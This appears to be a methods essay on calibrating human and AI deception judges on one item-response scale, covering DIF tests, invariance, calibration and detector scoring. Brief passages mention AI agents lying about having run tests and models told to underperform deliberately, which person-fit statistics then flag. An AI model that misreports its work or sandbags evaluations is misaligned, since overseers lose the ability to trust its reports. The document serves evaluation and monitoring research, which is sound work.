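People rarely accused anyone, even though they knew that half the statements were lies. An accusation could cost a statement's author a bonus, which may have made people reluctant to accuse but could not have affected the classifier. This bias doesn't explain the gap between their scores, however. With the same sensitivity but neutral criteria, people would score about 45% and the classifier 68%, widening the gap from 20 points to 23. The people's negative d′ is about two standard errors below zero. This may be due to chance, or the liars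 may have written more convincingly because they could win a bonus.

A bigger problem for this comparison is that the classifier had learned from about 1,200 labelled statements on the same topic, while each person saw a single statement and no examples. The study therefore doesn't show how people would do after the same practice. Nobody could fit an IRT model to the unaided judgements either, because with one answer per person and about one per statement, a wrong answer could equally mean a weak judge or a hard statement.

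Other comparisons don't use the same statements for people and models. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 text classifiers from 97 datasets. They estimate an average accuracy of 74.4% on balanced sets (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). They infer a ceiling of 70–75% for detecting lies from words, whatever the method, because people using structured methods also reach about 70%.

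The human and machine figures come from different collections of lies, so their agreement may be a coincidence. A quarter of the reports also used datasets that pair genuine TripAdvisor reviews with fake ones written by paid crowd workers. A classifier can learn to tell these two sources apart without learning anything about deception. Testing a classifier on a different dataset lowered its predicted accuracy by 4.7 points, but only 24% of the models were tested this way. The pooled accuracy also combines lies and truths, so it doesn't measure bias.

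I would not read the ceiling as a limit on current AI systems. The review's literature search ended in March 2025, and the large language models it covered were mostly prompted without training for the task. They did slightly worse than simple statistical models. The review also excluded lies told by language models, where the evidence may be quite different.

A human score can also depend on a machine's advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people each read ten statements, half of them honest, and saw an AI's verdict on each before giving their own on a slider. With an accurate AI, people reached an AUROC of 0.76 (guessing gives 0.5), while the AI reached 0.90. With an inaccurate AI, the figures were 0.57 for people and 0.54 for the AI.

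The experiment measures how far people followed good advice, so 0.90 against 0.76 should not be read as a comparison of lie-detection ability. The AI was fictitious. The researchers used the true labels to produce its verdicts, which were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. The statements came from the collection of mostly truthful lies described earlier, on which the best real classifier scored 64%. People particularly resisted accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved the accurate AI's accusations an average of 17 points towards honesty, but its verdicts of honesty only 3 points towards deception.

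Pooling may also have lowered the human AUROC, because it combines ratings from people who use the slider differently, while the AI's ratings all follow one rule. If each person had an AUROC of 0.80, the pooled figure would fall to 0.76 when people's average slider positions varied about two-thirds as much as one person's ratings of similar statements. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it can't show how much the advice helped.

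Von Schenk and colleagues showed the classifier's verdict to another 510 people. Their accuracy was 56.5%, ten points above that of unaided people and ten below the classifier's. The share of lies that people caught rose from 15.7% to 36.9%, while false accusations hardly changed (22.7% and 23.9%). An evaluator who lets the human group use an AI assistant is therefore measuring a different baseline and should say so.

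### What a common scale requires

To put people and models on one scale, an evaluator first has to give them the same items with the same evidence. A transcript and the video it came from are different items, because the video may contain a nervous pause that the transcript leaves out. The testing procedure also matters. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* combined records from two public leaderboards that had used the same knowledge test, and found that estimated ability differed systematically between the leaderboards' procedures.

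The items must also measure the same construct in both groups. A language model might recognise a transcript from its training data, or notice a phrase that one sender uses only in deceptive replies. It would then get the right answer without detecting deception in any useful sense. People can also take shortcuts, but probably different ones.

Finally, the item parameters must hold for both groups. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the standard definition, which for a correct-or-incorrect item amounts to

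P(correct | θ, person) = P(correct | θ, model)

for every item and every level of ability θ. Knowing that a judge is a model, in other words, should not help to predict the answer once we know the judge's ability. *Joint Estimation* states that its own common item parameters depend on this assumption.

No response matrix can fully confirm the assumption. Suppose we extend the Rasch model with a term for an item's extra advantage to models:

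log-odds(judge i is correct on item j) = θᵢ − bⱼ + Gᵢuⱼ

Here Gᵢ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person, and uⱼ is how much easier item j is for models than for people of equal ability. If we add 1 to every uⱼ and subtract 1 from every model's ability, all the predictions stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether the models are more able or every item favors them. We can tell only whether some items favor models more than others do. To compare the abilities of models and people, the analyst has to assume that certain items favor neither group or that uⱼ averages zero across items.

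### Finding the items that favor one group

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) check whether people and models of equal ability succeed on an item at different rates. The oldest common method, Mantel–Haenszel, sorts judges into bands by their scores on the other items and compares people with models within each band. Here is a made-up example for one item.

| Score on the other items | People right / wrong | Models right / wrong |
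|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 60 / 40 | 4 / 6 |
| 15–19 | 80 / 20 | 6 / 4 |

The method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(AₖDₖ/Tₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ/Tₖ)

In band k, Aₖ people are right and Bₖ are wrong, Cₖ models are right and Dₖ are wrong, and Tₖ is the total number of judges. In the example, both bands have 110 judges, so Tₖ cancels and α = (360 + 320) / (160 + 120) = 2.43. At equal scores, people's odds of being right are about 2.4 times the models' odds. An α of 1 would mean no DIF. By a common convention, DIF is negligible if α is below 1.5 and large if α is 2 or more. When the item favors models, the same limits apply to 1/α.

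Logistic regression does the same job without bands:

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the judge's score on the other items. The coefficient β₂ measures a constant advantage for models, called uniform DIF. If β₃ isn't zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as the score rises, which is called non-uniform DIF. The analyst fits the regression with and without the last two terms and checks whether those terms improve the predictions.

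Both methods treat the score on the other items as a measure of ability, which is a serious weakness in deception detection. When people barely differ in skill, a high scorer is mostly lucky. Suppose every person has a 54% chance of being right about every item and every model has a 75% chance, with no DIF. A person who gets 75% of the other items right by luck still has a 54% chance on the next one. At equal scores, the odds ratio is therefore (0.54/0.46) / (0.75/0.25), or 0.39, and every item appears to have large DIF in the models' favor. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the whole test was unfair, because the gap comes from the models being better judges.

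Response bias causes a different error. Markowitz and Levine's AI judges were far more suspicious than people. If both groups had judged the same items with their usual accuracies, α would be about 0.15 for lies and 6.6 for truths. Every item would show large DIF, even though the two groups had almost the same sensitivity and might have ranked the items in the same order from least to most suspicious.

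Both problems become easier to handle if the analyst models the answer instead of its correctness:

log-odds(judge i calls item j deceptive) = βᵢ + δᵢxⱼ + sⱼ + Gᵢuⱼ

As before, βᵢ is the judge's bias, δᵢ the judge's sensitivity, xⱼ the item's label and sⱼ how suspicious the item looks. The new term uⱼ is how much more suspicious item j looks to models than to people. If the analyst makes u average zero among the lies and, separately, among the truths, any general difference in suspicion between models and people goes into β and any general difference in skill goes into δ, leaving only item-specific differences in u.

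For example, the average person has a 74% chance of accusing an honest witness who hesitates a lot (s = 1.5). The hesitation might not affect an AI judge that reads a cleaned-up transcript, which would make u = −1.5. With the bias and sensitivity of Markowitz and Levine's AI judges, this judge would have an 80% chance of accusing the witness, which is still higher than the average person's. Its chance would be 95% if the hesitation affected it as much as it affects people.

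### A test of students and six chatbots

Researchers at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel have applied both methods to people and chatbots. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* uses a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. The six chatbots were an older and a newer version of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each version took each test 20 times, which gave 120 sets of answers per test. The researchers then drew samples with ten people for every chatbot run and left out people whose scores were outside the chatbots' range.

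On the chemistry test, the students averaged about 71% and the chatbots 76%. The individual items look quite different.

| Chemistry item | What it asks for | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Interpreting an incomplete diagram of particles | 92% | 48% |
| 14 | A calculation in several steps from the volume of a gas | 83% | 46% |
| 16 | Tracking a solution's concentration through several changes | 43% | 92% |
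| 17 | Applying conservation of matter to a whole system | 48% | 98% |

The chatbots were 2.5 log-odds behind the students on item 6 and 3.9 ahead on item 17, and no single gap in ability can describe both results. The choice of items could therefore determine which group scores higher. The students averaged 87% and the chatbots 49% on items 6, 7, 14 and 15, but on items 12, 16, 17 and 19 the students averaged 46% and the chatbots 89%.

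The logistic method flagged ten items on each test. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 on the chemistry test and 29 on the entrance exam, including all 20 that the logistic method had flagged, but the two methods gave opposite directions for every one of those 20. On item 17, for example, the Mantel–Haenszel results put the chatbots at a disadvantage, despite their 98% score. The researchers treat this as a disagreement between methods. A reversed label seems much more likely to me, because if the methods really conflicted, they would not do so on every item. The raw scores also fit the directions from the logistic method.

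The researchers ran a placebo test to see how often the methods produce false alarms. They replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. Both groups now came from the same population, so any flagged item was a false alarm. On the entrance exam, the logistic method produced none. On the chemistry test, it was mostly stable but flagged three items in more than 10% of the runs. All three had item–rest correlations of 0.11 or less, so success on them had little to do with success on the rest of the test. The researchers recommend using the logistic method and restricting it to items with a correlation of at least 0.20.

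Mantel–Haenszel flagged many items in one or two of the 50 runs (2–4%) and a few in 8–10% of them. The researchers call this too noisy to rely on, but a false-alarm rate of 2–4% is within what is expected of a test at the 5% level, so only the few higher rates are evidence that the test is unreliable.

The placebo test couldn't show whether repeated runs of the same chatbot produce false alarms, because it used 60 separate people. The chatbot group consisted of six systems that each took the test 20 times. Runs of the same chatbot tend to repeat its mistakes, so the 120 runs carry much less information than 120 independent test takers would. The older and newer chatbots also formed two clusters of ability, so some of the DIF may come from differences among chatbots.

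Two chemistry experts looked for what the flagged items had in common. They concluded that the chatbots did well where fixed rules determine the answer and avoided traps built around common misconceptions. The chatbots did badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. These explanations are plausible but weakly tested, because the experts already knew which group each item favored and didn't compare the flagged items with unflagged ones.

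For deception, a table like the chemistry one would compare kinds of evidence. A language model may find a contradiction between a report and a 300-page log that few people would read to the end, while a person who knows the workplace may notice that an excuse makes no sense there. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of item, the model and the person could get similar total scores by succeeding on different items.

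### Are the same cases hard for people and models?

If items worked the same way for everyone, people and models would agree on which ones are hard, and they do to some extent. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) fits a joint model to data from people working alone, AI models working alone and people working with AI. The harder a question was for people, the less often the AI models got it right, with correlations of −0.40 for a GPT model and −0.58 for a Llama model. Human difficulty would therefore account for only 16% of the variation in how hard the questions were for the GPT model and 34% for the Llama model.

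Judging other people's texts may be a closer parallel to deception detection than answering questions. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 language models had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers used a many-facet Rasch model, which adds further influences on the score to the usual two:

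log-odds(rating c + 1 rather than c) = quality − severity − dimension − threshold

Each summary has a quality term and each judge has a severity term. The dimension term accounts for high marks being harder to get on some dimensions than on others, and the threshold is the size of the step from one rating to the next. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the people's ratings and the language models' ratings. For each summary and dimension, they then averaged how far the ratings were from the fitted model's predictions, a measure they call residual hardness. It shows where judges rated unpredictably even after the model had accounted for severe judges and weak summaries, but it isn't a difficulty parameter like b.

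| What the researchers compared | Correlation between people and models |
|---|---|
| Quality of each summary | 0.37 |
| Residual hardness of each summary | 0.28 |
| Residual hardness of each summary on each dimension | 0.15 |

People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good but hardly at all about which cases were hard to rate. Weak judges don't fully explain this result. Among only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but for hardness at the finest level it was 0.09.

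Noise probably accounts for part of the contrast. The model measured quality reliably in both groups (0.86 for people and 0.95 for language models), but an average of eight deviations from prediction is a rough measure of hardness. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the hardness measure had a reliability of 0.3 for people and 0.6 for models, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true one of about 0.35. Agreement about hardness may therefore be weak rather than almost absent.

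The differences between dimensions are harder to attribute to noise. The language models had the most trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with the article, where 75% of cases counted as hard for them and 51% for people. People had more trouble than the models with coherence, at 57% against 35%. Consistency is the dimension most like deception detection because the judge has to compare claims with evidence. However, the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and much stronger models may not share this weakness.

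*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) found a similar mismatch in the marking of schoolchildren's short answers. Across 890 results, the difficulty of a marking task for human experts had no detectable effect on how well language models did it, and some of the easiest tasks for people were the hardest for models. The results cover only ten questions, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

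Human difficulty estimates are therefore a poor guide to which deceptive transcripts will fool a model, though they remain valid for describing people. An evaluator who selects the transcripts that people found hardest will have a harder test for people, but not necessarily for the model.

### Joint models with several abilities

If one ability can't describe both groups, a joint model can use several. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, built one called CAIMIRA and fitted it to more than 300,000 answers to quiz questions from 155 trivia players and about 70 AI systems. In CAIMIRA, each judge has a skill and each item a difficulty on every dimension:

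P(correct) = σ(Σₖ rⱼₖ(sᵢₖ − dⱼₖ))

Here sᵢₖ is judge i's skill on dimension k, and dⱼₖ is item j's difficulty on that dimension. The relevance rⱼₖ is the weight of dimension k for that item, and each item's weights add up to 1.

Suppose ability has two dimensions and every item has a difficulty of 0. A person has skills of 1 and −1 on the two dimensions, and an AI model has skills of −1 and 1. On an item that weights the dimensions 0.9 and 0.1, the person has a 69% chance of being right and the AI model has a 31% chance. If the weights are reversed, the person has a 31% chance and the AI model has a 69% chance. On an item that weights both dimensions equally, each has a 50% chance. A one-dimensional IRT model would estimate the same ability for both judges and fit the items poorly.

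Gor and colleagues found that five dimensions were enough. People did best on questions that describe something indirectly, without naming the key people or places. Large language models such as GPT-4 Turbo did better on questions about historical events. CAIMIRA calculates relevance and difficulty from the text of a question, so it can make predictions about questions nobody has answered yet.

Most of the human players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers combined players of similar skill, in groups of up to 15, into artificial players. When several members of a group had answered the same question, the researchers used the majority answer. A group's majority answer is usually better than any one member's, so these artificial players are a poor guide to individual ability. All the players were also quiz enthusiasts. The questions had been public since 2011, so some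 may have been in the AI systems' training data.

CAIMIRA still assumes that an item's weights and difficulties are the same for people and machines. Adding dimensions makes that assumption easier to satisfy, partly because an analyst can always turn DIF into a new dimension by giving every model a skill of 1 on it, every person a skill of 0, and each item a weight equal to its DIF. The predictions stay the same. CAIMIRA's own weights can't be negative, but its item difficulties give it similar freedom. The new dimension is worth reporting as a second ability if it measures something meaningful, such as skill at reading logs. If it only records which test-takers are language models, it is better to describe the items as unfair.

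A joint model of deception detection would also need separate bias terms, or its first dimension might only measure how suspicious judges are. It would need judges who differ in skill too, so I expect several dimensions to help mainly on AI transcripts with checkable evidence, where judges could differ in their knowledge of code or their patience with long logs.

### The case against human tests for AI

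Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with tests made for people. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean it was dead.

Psychologists choose and score test items using answers from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, so the item parameters describe that population. The parameters may not apply to a language model, which is outside that population. The chemistry items support this.

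Another objection is that the trait may not exist in language models at all. Psychologists derived traits such as extraversion from differences among people, and those differences depend on having a body and a social life. Language models may differ from one another in other ways that need other concepts. This objection is strong for personality but weaker for deception detection, because each item has a correct answer that doesn't depend on human psychology. A model that catches 90% of the agents that lied about running tests has done so regardless of how it works internally. But the objection becomes stronger if someone infers from that score that the model will catch other kinds of lies, as we might infer for a person.

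Sühr and colleagues add that similar scores are weak evidence that a model responds as people do. On many personality questionnaires, half the questions are reverse-scored, so a model that gives the same answer to every question gets a middling score close to the human average. Similarly, an AI judge that calls everything deceptive scores 50% on a balanced set, close to the 54% that people average, but this doesn't show that it judges as people do.

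They therefore conclude that a comparison between people and models is meaningful only after a test for measurement invariance, and that AI needs tests of its own. They still accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and that setting models' scores beside people's can be informative, but they object to treating a model's score as a measurement of a human trait.

An evaluator who accepts these points could still anchor the scale on items that work the same way for both groups. This is the linking method described earlier, with people and models in place of lay people and researchers. The analyst holds the difficulty of the anchors equal across the groups and lets the difficulty of the other items differ. But these anchors are hard to identify. Analysts usually start with all the items, drop those that show DIF, and repeat until the list stops changing. If 60% of the items give models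 an advantage of one logit and the rest give none, this procedure is likely to keep the 60% as anchors and flag the fair items as favoring people.

An unflagged item may still be unfair. Neither method flagged item 20 on the chemistry test, which all the chatbots but only 55% of the students answered correctly. Perfect scores can disrupt both methods' calculations. An evaluator would do better to choose anchors for a reason, for example because the transcript gives the decisive evidence in one plain sentence, and then test them for DIF.

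An evaluator could also report a profile instead of a single ability, with separate human and model results for fabrications and omissions, each with and without a log. This doesn't assume that the different kinds of item measure the same thing, and it shows users where a model needs human help. But each result is less precise because it is based on fewer transcripts. For a judge scoring near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points on 100 transcripts, but 10 on each of four groups of 25.

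Some evaluators may prefer to treat differences in how much items favor people or models as random. If the items are a fair sample of the material that matters, those that favor people and those that favor models both belong in the average. This adds uncertainty to the comparison that adding judges cannot remove. If the advantage to models varies between items with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the extra standard error is 0.22 logits with 20 items and 0.10 with 100. Near 50% accuracy, that is about 5.6 and 2.5 percentage points.

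The most cautious option is to claim only how people and the model performed on these items. An evaluator could report that a model judged 72 of 100 transcripts correctly, that 200 adults from a described population averaged 55 on the same transcripts, and that both had the same logs and instructions. This claim requires correct labels and equal conditions, but it does not assume a common trait or invariance. It is enough for many decisions about whether to use an AI monitor, if the transcripts resemble the ones the monitor will read. Sühr and colleagues warn that a gap between people and a model on one task may not hold on the next, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison when the material changes.

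None of these replies settles what counts as one AI judge. DIF analysis compares groups, but there is no agreed population of language models to sample from. Thousands of public models derive from a few originals, and one model can behave like different judges under different prompts. Sühr and colleagues point out that invariance can also fail between language models, for example when developers have trained some more heavily on one subject. A score therefore applies only to the model and prompt that produced it.

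## Fitting the model when there are many people and few models

An evaluator who wants to put people and models on one scale usually has data from many people and few models. A study might have 200 people who each read 30 transcripts, and three language models that each read every transcript. The evaluator has to decide which answers to use to estimate the item values, how many independent judges the models should count as, and how wide the final interval should be.

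### People first or everyone together

One design calibrates the items on people alone. The evaluator fits the model to the human answers, holds the resulting item values fixed and then scores each AI judge. With the model of judges' answers described earlier, the second step is an ordinary logistic regression:

log-odds(AI judge calls item j deceptive) = β + δxⱼ + sⱼ

The suspicion values sⱼ come from the human fit, and the evaluator knows the labels xⱼ, so the software only has to estimate the AI judge's bias, β, and sensitivity, δ.

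The other design, concurrent calibration, puts people and models into one response matrix and estimates all the parameters together. Both designs assume that the items work the same way for people and models. An evaluator can partly test this by replacing sⱼ with λsⱼ and estimating λ. A value near 1 means that the AI judge tends to find the same items suspicious as people do, and a value near 0 means that it doesn't. If suspicion varies between items by 0.4 logits, the standard error of λ on 100 transcripts would be about 0.7, so distinguishing 0 from 1 would take several hundred transcripts.

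When the assumption fails, the choice of design affects which scores can be distorted. *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* warns that ignoring items that favor one group biases the estimates for both respondents and items. In a concurrent fit, the AI judges' answers can therefore distort the human baseline, whereas fitting the people's answers first limits any distortion from these items to the AI judges' scores.

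The choice also affects the zero point. If the evaluator calibrates on people, the average person is at 0. In a concurrent fit that treats people and models as one population, 0 is the average of all the judges. If 20 models average two logits above 200 people, the average person is at −0.18, and with 200 such models, at −1. Adding next year's models would then lower every human score, although no person had answered differently. The evaluator can avoid this by using the multiple-group model described earlier and fixing only the human average at 0. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting* used such a model for several sets of patients. The unit should remain the logit rather than the human standard deviation, which is close to zero. In the model of judges' answers, sⱼ averages zero within each label, so the human baseline is people's average β and δ.

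Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, used both designs in turn. They calibrated 820 reasoning problems on 53 entries together, 52 of them language models at particular settings and one a pilot group of people who could use AI tools. They then released the values for the 615 public problems so that others could score new models. Since people supplied only one of the 53 rows, those values describe difficulty for language models. The average participant was at 0.13 logits and the best 15 people at 1.73, above every model working alone. But each person had only 20 problems, and the researchers chose the best 15 by their estimated abilities, so luck probably explains part of the lead.

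Fixing the item parameters at values estimated from human answers can also expose a mismatch. Song and Hong did this in *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* and found that the simulated people's answers were more predictable than the Rasch model implies on 12 of 14 items. When they calibrated on the simulated answers alone, one of the two fits did not converge after 2,000 iterations because only 16 of 9,100 answers used the lowest category.

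Concurrent calibration carries the uncertainty in the item values through to the final scores, but it can fail on sparse data. *Modeling Response Time and Responses in Multidimensional Health Measurement* fitted three batches of data together and added the fourth with fixed values, because its larger models would not converge on all four at once. For a human baseline, calibrating on people first is the safer default. With 60 people and three models per transcript, the models would supply under 5% of the answers, so a large difference between the concurrent and people-first fits would suggest that something is wrong.

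### Repeated runs and related models

A language model that takes a test 20 times fills 20 rows of the response matrix but is still one judge. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out that repeated queries can reduce noise without adding respondents. The chemistry study has 120 runs, 20 from each of six chatbots. If two runs of the same chatbot correlate at 0.8 in which items they get right, the formula used earlier for grouped items gives 120/(1 + 19 × 0.8), so the 120 runs carry about as much information as seven independent judges.

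Repeated runs add little to the precision of one AI judge's score. Suppose the judge is right about 70% of 100 transcripts, with the same correlation between runs. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points with one run, 4.2 with five and 4.1 with twenty. An analyst who counted five runs as 500 separate answers would report 2.0. Patel and colleagues, who had five AI graders score the answers, avoided this error by averaging the runs before fitting. This left one entry for each combination of model setting, problem and grader.

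Related models cause a milder version of the same problem. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard, which included 869 distinct models but only 50 combinations of base family and size. They consider the duplication harmless for item values but not for anything that depends on the number of models. When they calibrated two random halves of the entries separately, the item difficulties correlated at 0.992. Both halves contain related models, so splitting the entries by family would be a harder test.

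An analyst can allow for these relationships with extra terms. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, did so for coding agents, each of which combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts. The data were 166 public runs on 500 programming tasks, and the formula splits each run's ability into three random terms:

ability of a run = model + scaffold + this particular pairing

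Where models and scaffolds were properly mixed, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and their pairing for 5%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and for those the data could hardly separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. An evaluator who tests each AI judge with a single prompt has the same problem. In a deception test, β and δ would each need terms for the model, the prompt and their pairing. Prompts might matter far more for β than scaffolds did for coding, because prompts strongly changed the bias of Markowitz and Levine's AI judges.

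Bulut also found that runs labeled with the same model and scaffold can differ in ability. When the fit already included one such run, the 95% interval for a new one covered its actual ability only 58% of the time. The runs may have used different versions of the scaffold or different numbers of attempts.

Three models are too few to estimate the variation between models well, so the evaluator should report each one separately. A general claim about AI judges requires more models. Suppose five unrelated models beat people by an average of 17 points, and their accuracies have a standard deviation of 6 points. The 95% interval for the average advantage of such models is about 17 ± 7.5 points, however many transcripts the models read. If two of the five share a base model, the evaluator can estimate the interval by resampling whole model families.

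### When estimates become unreliable

The largest test of IRT on this kind of data is a simulation study. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, took item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial response matrices from them under three IRT models. Because the data were artificial, the researchers knew the right answers. They compared four ways of estimating them over 18,000 conditions:

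- marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of ability;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values;
- variational inference, which replaces that set of draws with a simpler approximation;
- a neural network estimator.

Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scale could give unreliable rankings and item values when there were few models or ability was not normally distributed. According to Bulut, the study found that data from 30 test-takers give poor estimates of item values. It advises analysts to simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether they get the same values back.

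A deception test with 100 transcripts is small enough for the classical methods. The warning about ability distributions matters more, because when a concurrent fit treats people and capable models as one population, that population's ability distribution has two peaks, with most people near chance and the models well above them.

Bulut's own simulations look more encouraging, with estimated task difficulties correlating at 0.96 with the true ones from only 27 or 54 runs per artificial leaderboard. However, Bulut used a Rasch-type model, which needs only one value per task, both to generate the data and to fit it, and the simulated abilities varied widely. An evaluator who has a handful of similar AI judges and also wants to estimate discriminations should expect much worse results.

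Some stability checks are harder to pass than others. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that difficulties remained stable across 12 refits, each leaving out a different one of the 12 models. Each refit shares 11 models with the original, so only a very unusual model would change much. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) compared fits from three folds of the data, with only 18 models available. On one benchmark of 1,124 prompts, the similarities between prompts correlated at only about 0.30 from one fold to another.

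### Eight safety benchmarks and the effect of priors

In their safety study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied IRT to answers from a fairly large set of 192 language models on eight benchmarks. They kept 5,067 items after dropping those that every model answered alike. They estimated one ability per benchmark for each model, then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

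| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

A model's strictness in refusing requests closely resembles a judge's response bias. A model scores well on HarmBench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering requests that only look harmful, so a model that refuses everything does well on the first and badly on the second. Abilities on the two benchmarks correlated negatively, as judges' accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths do when the judges differ mainly in suspicion. Averaging the benchmarks would hide how strict a model is, just as percentage correct hides a judge's readiness to accuse.

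The study also measured how much small samples exaggerate discrimination. If an item happens to split the models perfectly, with every stronger one right and every weaker one wrong, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. An analyst who picks the items with the highest estimates therefore picks many that are high by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half at random, chose the 25 most discriminating items in one half and re-estimated them in the other. Those items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

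Regularisation reduces this problem by pulling extreme estimates towards ordinary values. The researchers put a prior on each item's discrimination and on its intercept, which sets how often models succeed on the item. A prior states which values are plausible before seeing the data. With these priors, the share of apparent discrimination that the "best" items retained rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, which is a large improvement but still a considerable loss.

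A prior that suits language models may not suit people. Human discriminations in lie detection may be around 0.04 when the standard deviation of ability is set to 1. A log-normal prior centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, gives almost no probability to 0.04, so it would pull the estimates upwards and exaggerate differences between judges. The evaluator should use a prior that allows values near zero, or estimate the spread of sensitivity directly and let it shrink towards zero.

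Fitted item values can also help detect a model that underperforms on purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. A person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a pattern of answers is at the model's estimated ability, flagged at least 80% of the selective cases, but also 10% of ordinary models. It flagged only 35% of the models that changed their behavior on every item, because their answers looked like those of ordinary models with a different ability. In a deception test with human item values, an AI judge doing its best could also be flagged if the items it finds hard differ from those humans find hard.

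### Detectors that output a probability

Many detectors give a probability of deception instead of a verdict. The simplest way to fit them into the model is to label every item above a cut-off deceptive. This discards the detector's confidence, and the result depends on the cut-off. If a detector gives every lie a probability of 1% and every truth 0.1%, it separates them perfectly, but a cut-off of 50% labels every item truthful, so the detector's δ is zero.

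The alternative is to enter the probability itself as a fractional response. If q is the detector's probability and P is the fitted chance of the answer "deceptive", the item contributes

q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

to the quantity that the software maximises. With q equal to 0 or 1, this is the usual formula for a verdict. For the detector above, if all items look equally suspicious, the fit gives δ = 2.3 and β = −5.8, which correctly describes a detector that can tell lies from truths but rates both as improbable.

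Scores from fractional responses are not comparable with those of people who give verdicts. A detector that assigns a 70% probability of lying to every lie and 30% to every truth is right every time with a cut-off of 50%. Its fractional responses, however, give δ = 1.7, the same as a judge who is right 70% of the time. Fractional scoring therefore penalises a cautious detector even if it ranks every lie above every truth.

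*Joint Estimation* found a difference between leaderboards that seems to be partly a shift of this kind. For 22 language models, one leaderboard gave the probability of the correct option and the other gave right-or-wrong records. The right-or-wrong records tended to produce higher ability estimates. When the researchers converted the probabilities to right-or-wrong records by taking the most likely option as the model's answer, most of the overall gap in accuracy disappeared.

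With item values fixed, ability estimates were much more precise from probabilities (typical standard error 0.13) than from right-or-wrong answers (0.50). Combining the two gave 0.18, worse than probabilities alone, because the method gave the noisier right-or-wrong answers equal weight. Standard errors for fractional responses need a robust formula based on the observed variation in the responses, because the usual formula assumes they vary as much as yes-or-no answers do.

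To compare a detector with people, the evaluator should put their answers in the same form. One option is to choose the detector's cut-off on separate transcripts and compare its verdicts with people's. Another is to ask people for probabilities too, although people use such scales differently. The fractional fit is still useful for comparing detectors with one another.

### How many items a given precision takes

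Fisher information measures how much an item tells us about a judge's ability. It is large when a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of success:

I(θ) = P′(θ)² / [P(θ)(1 − P(θ))]

Here P′ is the slope of the item's curve. Information adds across independent items, and the standard error of the judge's estimated ability is about 1/√(total information). In the two-parameter model the formula reduces to a²P(1 − P), so doubling an item's discrimination, a, quadruples its information when its difficulty matches the judge's ability.

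Without a chance floor, an item with a = 1 whose difficulty equals the judge's ability has a P of 0.5 and information of 0.25. Sixty such items give total information of 15 and a standard error of 0.26 logits. With a floor at 50%, as in a two-way task, P is 0.75 and the slope is halved to 0.125, so the information per item is 0.125²/(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.083. Sixty items give a total of 5 and a standard error of 0.45 logits. A two-way task therefore needs 180 items to reach the standard error that 60 items give without a floor.

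The floor does even more damage when the items are too hard.

| Sixty items with a = 1 | Standard error without a floor | Standard error with a 50% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Two logits too hard for the judge | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| Matched to the judge | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Two logits too easy | 0.40 | 0.58 |

On very hard items, nearly all correct answers are lucky guesses. The most informative items on a two-choice test have a difficulty about half a logit below the judge's ability, and the judge gets these right 81% of the time. A test made only of transcripts that fool most people would therefore measure people poorly, although it might suit a much stronger AI judge.

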